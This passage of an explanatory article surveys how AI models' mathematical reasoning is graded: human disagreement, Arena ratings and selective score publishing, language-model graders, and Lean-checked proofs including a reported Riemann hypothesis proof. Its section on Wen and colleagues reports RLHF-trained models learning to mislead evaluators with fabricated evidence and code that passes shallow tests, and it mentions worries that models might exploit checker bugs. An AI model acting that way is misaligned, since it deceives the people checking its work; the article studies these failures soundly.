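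Better guidelines help less when graders disagree about what good reasoning is. The proof of the functional equation moves from f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²) to f(a − b) = f(a) − f(b) for all non-negative a and b, which is valid because every non-negative number is the square of some number. A research mathematician may find that reason too obvious to write down, while a teacher may want to see that the student knows it. Guidelines could make the grades more consistent by requiring the reason or allowing its omission, but either rule would adopt one grader's standard over the other's.

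Correct proofs also differ in quality. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's authors compared pairs of solutions on five qualities, including computational ease (avoiding brute-force calculation), cognitive simplicity (being easy to follow), insight (introducing ideas that are useful elsewhere) and elegance (being simple, creative or unexpectedly efficient). For each quality, 40 of the comparisons were made twice. An outside annotator with olympiad experience then judged a further 22 pairs for comparison with the authors' verdicts.

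| Quality | Agreement among authors | Outside annotator's agreement with authors |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% |
| Insightfulness | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% |

In these figures, two annotators score 100% if they have the same preference, 50% if only one of them has a preference, and 0% if they have opposite preferences. Unlike kappa, the scores are not corrected for chance. Annotators who chose at random would score at least 50%, so agreement on conciseness was hardly better than chance.

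The annotators explained that solutions were wordy in different ways, and that their verdicts depended on which kind of wordiness they noticed most. The disagreement came partly from a vague standard, so Petrov and colleagues adopted a precise one. They have a language model shorten each solution as far as possible without changing the argument, then divide the original length by the new length. This ratio agrees with the human verdicts 59.9% of the time, about as often as the annotators agree with each other. It is more consistent than they are, but a reader who minds repetition more than long explanations could still reasonably disagree with the result.

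Judgements of elegance may reflect a difference in taste. The authors, who know each other and had discussed the project, agreed closely with each other but much less with the outsider. With only 22 comparisons, the 16-point gap in agreement could easily be chance, but we would expect such a gap if colleagues come to share preferences.

Even graders who agree on which proof is shorter may disagree on which is better. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert may want a compressed argument while a novice needs the details, and that a proof heavy in calculation is tedious to read but less likely to skip a small step. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has five measures, and they say that only adaptivity, the ability to solve a problem by a requested method, has a direction everyone should prefer.

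ProofRank uses automated measures to compare 13 models on 382 competition problems, and it compares two solutions only if both are correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Except for adaptivity, models' ranks on these measures correlated only weakly with their ranks on accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.4. A correctness score is therefore a poor guide to which model's proofs a reader would find most useful.

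### What an average hides

Averaging marks can hide disagreement among judges. If ten experts mark a proof out of seven, the average is 4 whether they all give it 4 or five give it 7 and five give it 1. A 4 suggests that the proof is about half finished, but in the second case none of the experts thinks so. Discussing a proof until everyone agrees can hide just as much, because the record then contains only one mark and a reader cannot tell whether somebody found an error or simply gave way.

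Much of the case for reporting the spread of judgements comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, some people will say that "A man is holding a violin on a stage" implies that a man is performing, while others will say that he may be tuning it. Dataset builders commonly collected about five labels for each example and kept the majority label. For ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal collected 100 labels for each of more than 4,600 examples.

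People disagreed substantially on many of these examples. The models of the time were almost always right where people agreed, but hardly better than guessing where people were divided. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't distinguish between an answer marked wrong that 45 out of 100 people chose and one that nobody chose.

Reporting the spread of judgements makes less sense when the disagreement comes from a mistake. If one of three referees finds a fatal error in a proof, the proof is wrong even if the other two accepted it. Researchers should correct mistakes and clarify vague rules first, then report whatever disagreement remains. Cost also limits how well they can measure the spread. A hundred people can label a sentence cheaply, but First Proof had at most three referees for each solution, too few to estimate a spread. Publishing each referee's verdict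 and reasons would still be more informative than publishing only the combined decision.

### Votes from the public

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, avoids the shortage of experts by asking the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two models without their names, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank players in sports and games. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

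P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. This method accounts for the strength of each opponent and allows comparisons between models that were never paired.

The formula assumes that the votes are a fair sample and that preferences are consistent, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The ratings are also averages, so they don't show how much voters disagree. A 64% chance of winning could mean that every voter picks A 64% of the time, or that 64% of voters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

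Voters can choose an answer for any reason, and on a hard question they may be unable to tell which is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, confident or flattering. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

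Companies have an incentive to exploit such preferences. In April 2025, after questions about Meta's Llama 4 entry, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to add the publicly released version (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

Statistical adjustments can remove some of these distortions. ProofRank's version of the Bradley-Terry formula includes a term for its automated judge's tendency to prefer whichever proof comes first. A similar term could adjust for the difference in length between two answers, but it could also remove credit that a longer answer deserves for being more complete.

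### Choosing which scores to publish

Companies can also improve their ratings by entering many versions of a model, releasing the best one and leaving the other scores unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data from two million Arena votes and found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

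A rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest rating among several versions of a model tends to be too high, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

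Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that error.

Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations showed a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, according to one passage of their paper, and about 50 points for 20 versions, according to another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, an amount the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

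A rough calculation also suggests that luck alone has a modest effect. With a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average. Larger gains require real differences between the versions. Arena considers such gains legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the version voters like most may not reason best, and new votes will not correct a lead that comes from a pleasing style.

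Singh and colleagues also argued that companies that enter more models, and whose models appear more often, receive more of the voters' questions, which they can use for training. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result does not show how people would have voted.

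Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models in Arena. Arena has since built a business selling evaluations to companies, including the developers it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026.

Arena has changed some of its rules, but its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the central one, which lets companies test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a company then releases one of these models, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the benefit of luck. Outsiders still cannot see how many versions a company tried or how the others scored. Willison said Arena had not addressed this complaint in its first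 response.

Besides preference, Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks such as coding and document analysis (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Human approval becomes less reliable as a measure when developers also train models to win it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to write answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, the model may learn to produce more like them.

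Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the reading task, they trained one version on people's judgements of arguments and another on votes from Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs, and they had found that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

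They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had written an answer before or after the training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

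| Task and source of reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. After one model was trained on judgements of arguments, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers to the reading questions, which is worse than chance.

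The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluators' first test.

The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. RLHF itself does not seem to be the cause either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for actually being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

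The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. An expert who spends hours on a proof is in a much better position to judge it. Wen and colleagues suggest that people giving the kind of feedback Arena collects may spend only about a minute on it, so Arena's voters are no better placed than the evaluators were. The models are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people.

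ProofRank provides some newer evidence that wrong reasoning can look attractive. When Petrov and colleagues stopped excluding incorrect solutions, the five most accurate models' ratings for conciseness, ease, simplicity and diversity fell in 18 of 20 cases, while the other eight models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. Models that failed to solve a problem often wrote short, high-level arguments that scored better than correct proofs. This shows why graders need to check that a proof is correct before rewarding it for clarity or elegance. The ratings were automated and did not assess correctness, so they do not show that people would have believed the wrong solutions.

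## Language models as graders of reasoning

Expert grading is hard to scale, so many researchers use language models as graders. Models are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, so researchers compare their grades with those of experts.

### Three kinds of grader

One kind of grader is a general-purpose language model, which needs a suitable prompt but no special training. It receives the problem and the whole solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and writes a critique that ends in a verdict or a mark.

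Another kind of grader receives a solution divided into numbered steps and returns the number of the first step with an error, or −1 if it finds none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a problem that asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model's solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign and leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The grader should return the number of the step with the false identity. A general-purpose model can attempt this from a prompt, while training a specialised grader would require many solutions with the first error marked.

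A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning trace. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a number, such as the probability that the step is correct. It takes the problem and the trace so far as input, and is trained on many labelled steps. Developers can use the scores to reward good steps during training or to choose among several solutions. The scores are hard to check because they come without reasons, although some newer graders give reasons before the score.

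### Where the labels for steps come from

For PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023, annotators read a model's solutions to competition problems and labelled the steps 1, 0 or −1. Each label applies to the step itself, so a false step should get a −1 even if the solution reaches the right answer.

Labelling by hand is slow. The developers of Math-Shepherd, a process reward model from 2024, instead estimated how often a step leads to the right answer. To do this, a language model continues the solution from that step several times:

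label = continuations that reach the right answer / continuations tried

Such labels measure a step's utility rather than its validity, so they can reward a wrong step. Suppose that a solution to the olympiad functional equation checks that f(x) = kx works, then states without justification that there are no other solutions. Every continuation will probably give f(x) = kx as the answer, so this step gets a label of 1. Another solution correctly proves that f is additive. If only three of eight continuations from there reach the answer, this valid step gets a label of 0.375. A process reward model trained on such labels would learn to score the unsupported step above the valid one.

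The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so they may be wrong for steps written by another model. A strong model might correct an arithmetic slip and reach the right answer, which would give the slip a high label, while a weak model would carry the slip through to a wrong answer.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test how well graders find the first error in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems from four collections. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first wrong step, using a reference solution. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, including those on which no three annotators agreed. The first three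 annotators had all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest collection.

The labels also show how often a right answer came with an invalid trace.

| Problem collection | Level | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 3.5% (7 of 200) |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% (94 of 500) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% (161 of 500) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% (259 of 500) |

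The rate was higher on harder problems for every model, so one or two unreliable models do not explain it. The exact percentages are less certain, because the discarded solutions were probably among the hardest to judge. The models all date from 2024.

ProcessBench scores a grader by measuring its accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and on sound ones (b), then combining the two as F1 = 2ab / (a + b). A grader with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 72%, while one that calls every solution correct scores zero.

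| Grader | Type | Average F1 | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Process reward model, estimated labels | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 56.5% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9% | 82.4% |

The process reward model trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd, but the two started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained several process reward models in the same set-up, which allows a fairer comparison. The one trained on machine-made labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, which supports the view that human labels still matter for locating errors.

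Prompted models have an advantage because they can reason about a step before judging it, and o1-mini beat every process reward model in the study by a wide margin. Since this small model from 2024 already scored 87.9%, ProcessBench probably does little to distinguish current graders.

### ProofAutoGrader

After finding the first error in a proof, a grader must still decide how many marks the proof deserves. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, a grader from Google DeepMind that marks proofs on the olympiad scale. It prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and guidelines for that problem. The prompt allows four marks: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress and 0 for anything less.

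The team compared ProofAutoGrader's marks with those of human experts on 840 solutions, from 14 models attempting 60 problems each. They averaged each model's marks separately over the 30 basic problems and the 30 advanced ones. The correlation between the experts' averages and the grader's was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

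Marks for individual solutions were less reliable. ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" with "partial", which are only one mark apart, but it also made serious mistakes and tended to be too generous. Luong and colleagues describe a solution that assumed that if A is at least B and A is at least C, then B must be at least C. They say the grader often misses plausible-looking errors like this. Another solution used an unexpected method but left a condition out of a lemma. A human grader saw that the gap was easy to fill and gave the solution 6, while ProofAutoGrader marked it as wrong.

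Models did much worse with no reference solution or guidelines. On IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded solutions from the same project, models had to place each solution in one of four categories of roughly equal size. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Checking final answers against a key is far easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people in 791 of 800 cases when that was its only task.

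Luong and colleagues used human marks for their main results on proofs and recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human graders when individual marks matter.

### How a correlation can hide wrong verdicts

Averages can agree closely even when individual marks do not. If a grader gives one proof two marks too many and another two too few, the average for the model that wrote them stays the same. A correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift every model's average by the same amount.

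If a grader passes every correct proof and one in eight flawed proofs, a model whose proofs are correct 20% of the time will score 30% (20% + 80%/8).

| Proofs that are correct | Score from the grader | Share of accepted proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 47.5% | 16% |
| 60% | 65% | 8% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 3% |

Plotted against the true rates, the four scores lie exactly on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. Yet a third of the weakest model's accepted proofs are flawed. This doesn't affect how the models rank, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use one of the proofs or a developer who wants to train a model on them.

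The ranking is reliable only if the grader is equally lenient with every model. If the 40% model wrote more convincing flawed proofs and the grader passed half of them, that model would score 70% and overtake the 60% model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training made wrong answers more convincing to people, which suggests that models could differ in this way.

High correlations are also easier to get when the models differ greatly in ability. On DeepMind's basic problems, the experts gave the models average scores ranging from 11.9% to 89.0%, and even a rough grader could put such models in about the right order.

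### What a grader needs to know

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured grading errors on individual proofs and looked for ways to reduce them. Their dataset, ProofBench, which is unrelated to DeepMind's set of problems, contains 435 solutions by three models to 145 competition problems. Five experts gave the solutions marks out of seven, using marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and could depart from a scheme when a solution used a different valid approach.

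The team then had several models grade the solutions with different amounts of help. The best was o3.

| What o3 received besides the problem and solution | Average error (marks out of 7) | Within one mark of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% |

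ProofGrader, the team's final design, uses both documents and combines several runs. Two experts marking the same solution were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time, and ProofGrader comes fairly close to that level of agreement but does not reach it.

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave an average of 1.7 marks too many to proofs that the experts had marked 0, 1 or 2. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader with no solution to compare against cannot tell how much of the problem a proof has solved. The marking scheme improved o3's agreement with the experts the most, but the experts had used the same scheme, so agreement may be lower in practice. When the team gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its agreement with the experts fell.

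A grader with errors of this size can still be good at choosing among many attempts. In another experiment, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all of them. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 marks, compared with 4.62 for the best proof of each problem. A grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank proofs that received the same answer.

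### Cheap graders, frontier graders and experts

Grading can be expensive if it requires a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at the time. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether grading requires one, probably because only one of the studies provided reference solutions.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller models as graders of three sets of olympiad-level proofs. Each model received only the problem and the proof. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models also changed their verdicts more often when given the same proof again.

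The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated a faulty argument as if it were sound, and sometimes they noticed that a justification was missing, made one up and accepted the proof.

The gap disappeared with a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared models' pass/fail decisions with human graders' on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, counting a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass.

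| Grader | Agreement with human graders | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Failing every solution | 71.5% | $0 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the table shows the best of four runs, and the average across the four was 85.1%. The last row shows the agreement a grader could reach without reading anything. The differences between the four models are small enough to be due to chance. The frontier models were still somewhat better at ranking solutions by quality.

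These comparisons do not show whether any of the models grades as well as an expert. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tested this on the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. People planted errors in correct solutions, with each error meant to lose a certain number of marks, and two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions. The experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model reached 0.70 in agreement with the human marks, a level that some researchers in educational testing consider acceptable for automated scoring. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

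A planted error may be harder to spot than a model's own mistake, because the rest of the proof is sound. With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 could also be chance. But some models were clearly poor graders. Kimi-K2.5 reached only 0.28 with full information, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts, and gave over two marks too many on average. With Grayzel's results, this suggests that good model graders can usually separate passes from fails when they have a reference solution, but are less reliable at giving partial credit.

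### What biases a grader

A model might favour its own proofs when grading. Ma and colleagues tested this by comparing three graders' marks with those of the experts. In the table, a positive number means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
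| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 marks too many, but the other two graders also overrated Gemini's proofs, so some of the excess probably comes from how those proofs look. DeepSeek-R1 overrated Gemini's proofs about as much as its own, and o3 marked its own proofs harshly. The evidence that models favour their own proofs is therefore mixed, but the risk is large enough that a company's model should not be the only judge of that company's results.

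A polished proof can also mislead a grader. When Ma and colleagues examined ProofGrader's larger errors, they found that it sometimes rewarded sophisticated techniques even though the central claims were false. It also gave credit to solutions whose structure resembled the marking scheme, although a proof can match that structure and still lack a necessary argument. ProofGrader was too harsh about as often, for example by deducting marks twice for one flaw or requiring a reason for every tiny step.

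The wording of the prompt also affects a grader's accuracy. When Naik and colleagues told graders to check proofs strictly step by step, the graders rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. They suspect that a grader working this way can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

### Panels and human review

Combining several verdicts can reduce these errors. Naik and colleagues gave a single model a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were positive. On one test set, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, close to that of the frontier models.

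While searching for prompts, they also found one that uses the model's tendency to fill in missing arguments. It instructs the model to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

A panel can also consist of different models, and the rule for combining their verdicts then matters a great deal. Grayzel had GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B grade all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Under a majority vote, the panel passed 91.2% of the solutions that the human graders had passed, but the human graders had failed 25.6% of the solutions it passed. Requiring all three models to agree on a pass reduced that share to 14.5%, but the panel then passed only 77.7% of the solutions that the human graders had passed.

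Requiring all three models to agree would have worked far better if their mistakes had been unrelated. Their individual error rates imply that all three would then have wrongly passed only about three of the 659 solutions that people had failed, rather than the roughly 45 they did pass. Some of these were probably borderline, since a human mark of 5 counted as a fail, but models also tend to overlook the same errors.

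MathArena, a project by Balunovic and colleagues, combines human review with a panel of language models that grade written proofs criterion by criterion. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* describes the procedure for the 2026 US olympiad. The team reformatted the solutions, which presumably made it harder for a judge to recognise its own style. Three models, including GPT-5.4, then marked them. If the three marks were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, a person reviewed the solution.

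Using the lowest mark limits favouritism, because a generous judge cannot raise a score on its own. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and a contestant, but its solutions could get full marks only if the other two judges or a human reviewer also gave full marks. The rule protects less against harshness, because a judge that marked competing models too strictly could take up to two marks off a solution without triggering a review.

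The rule also lowers scores when a judge mistakenly marks a proof too low. If each of three judges independently marked 5% of perfect proofs slightly too low, about 14% of perfect proofs would lose marks.

Experts read only the solutions on which the judges differ widely, which saves them a great deal of time. But if all three judges miss the same flaw and give the proof a 7, it gets full marks without expert review.

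## Proofs checked by computer

A proof checker applies fixed rules instead of judging, as a panel of graders would, whether an argument is convincing. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every expression has exactly one meaning, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, partly because its library, Mathlib, already contains much verified mathematics.

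### A short proof in Lean

This Lean file is about the olympiad equation from the first section, f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y):

```
import Mathlib

theorem kx_works (k x y : ℝ) :
    k * (x^2 - y^2) = x * (k * x) - y * (k * y) := by
  ring
```

The text between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement. It means that the two sides are equal for all real numbers k, x and y, that is, f(x) = kx satisfies the equation. The proof is the single word `ring`, which calls a program for routine algebra. That program writes out a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step applies a permitted rule and that the steps lead to the statement. Users have to trust the kernel, but not `ring` or the author of the file.

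Two people who run the same checker on the same file should get the same result. First Proof's referees had to decide whether a gap was minor, but in Lean any gap is an error until somebody fills it. If a checker runs out of time or memory before it finishes, it has not rejected the proof.

Checking proofs by computer is a crude measure of reasoning because it gives no partial credit and because a model may fail only by writing poor Lean. A model that translates a prose proof into Lean may also repair the argument, so the checker's acceptance shows that the theorem is true but not that the original proof was complete.

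### Whether the statement is the right one

The file above proves only what the guess-and-check attempt established. The olympiad problem asks for all the solutions, which requires another statement:

```
theorem only_kx (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x y, f (x^2 - y^2) = x * f x - y * f y) :
    ∃ k, ∀ x, f x = k * x := by
  sorry
```

This means that if f satisfies the equation, then there is some k such that f(x) = kx for every x. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. The kernel has no access to the problem in English, so it would accept the first theorem whether or not it matched the problem, and a person has to compare the two.

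OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, estimates that the code for about 38 of those 290 does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always included the main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with verified code could easily have assumed it did.

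Some statements are hard for anyone to check. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because a wrong definition will often make a theorem false, and therefore impossible to prove, but it can also make the theorem easier to prove.

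A file can also declare as an axiom something it should prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. An unfinished proof shows up in the same list.

### The cost of translation

Formal proof used to be too laborious for most purposes. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers who verified seL4, a piece of operating-system software, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. Models now do much of this work, and Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

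Computer-checked proofs can be enormous. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the Xena post's author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage.

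### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers.

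Mathlib already contained this statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal more than a year earlier, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks, recorded in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

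| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others compiled it | No errors |
| What does the proof assume? | Lean listed the axioms behind the main theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
| Does it prove the right statement? | Two tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and at least four other checkers examined the proof | All accepted it |

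Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This connection matters little, because the proof-checking software, not Claude, determined whether the proof was valid, and dozens of people reproduced the same exported proof.

Mathematicians used several checkers because any one might have a bug, and independently written checkers are unlikely to share one. Models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls worries that a model might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. One checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) adds that the software used to build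 and run con-leche could still have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust.

Accounts differ on when the last checks finished. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the kernel was still checking the full export on 22 November, although Lean's own checker had already accepted every file separately.

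A shorter proof soon made this unimportant. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, including Lean's own, and all accepted it. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers could identify only about 8% of the original as unused code, so the reduction required a thorough rewrite. Building the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine.

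The checks leave no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true, but they are less informative about how well Claude reasons. Claude cannot have memorised a proof, because none existed, and mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years. The result is therefore very strong evidence of what a model can achieve with an expert's help. But it is a single success on a problem from outside any fixed test set, so it gives no success rate. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) had complained in August that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the amount of human help. A proof checker cannot provide this information. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's own account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

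### Between prose and formal proof

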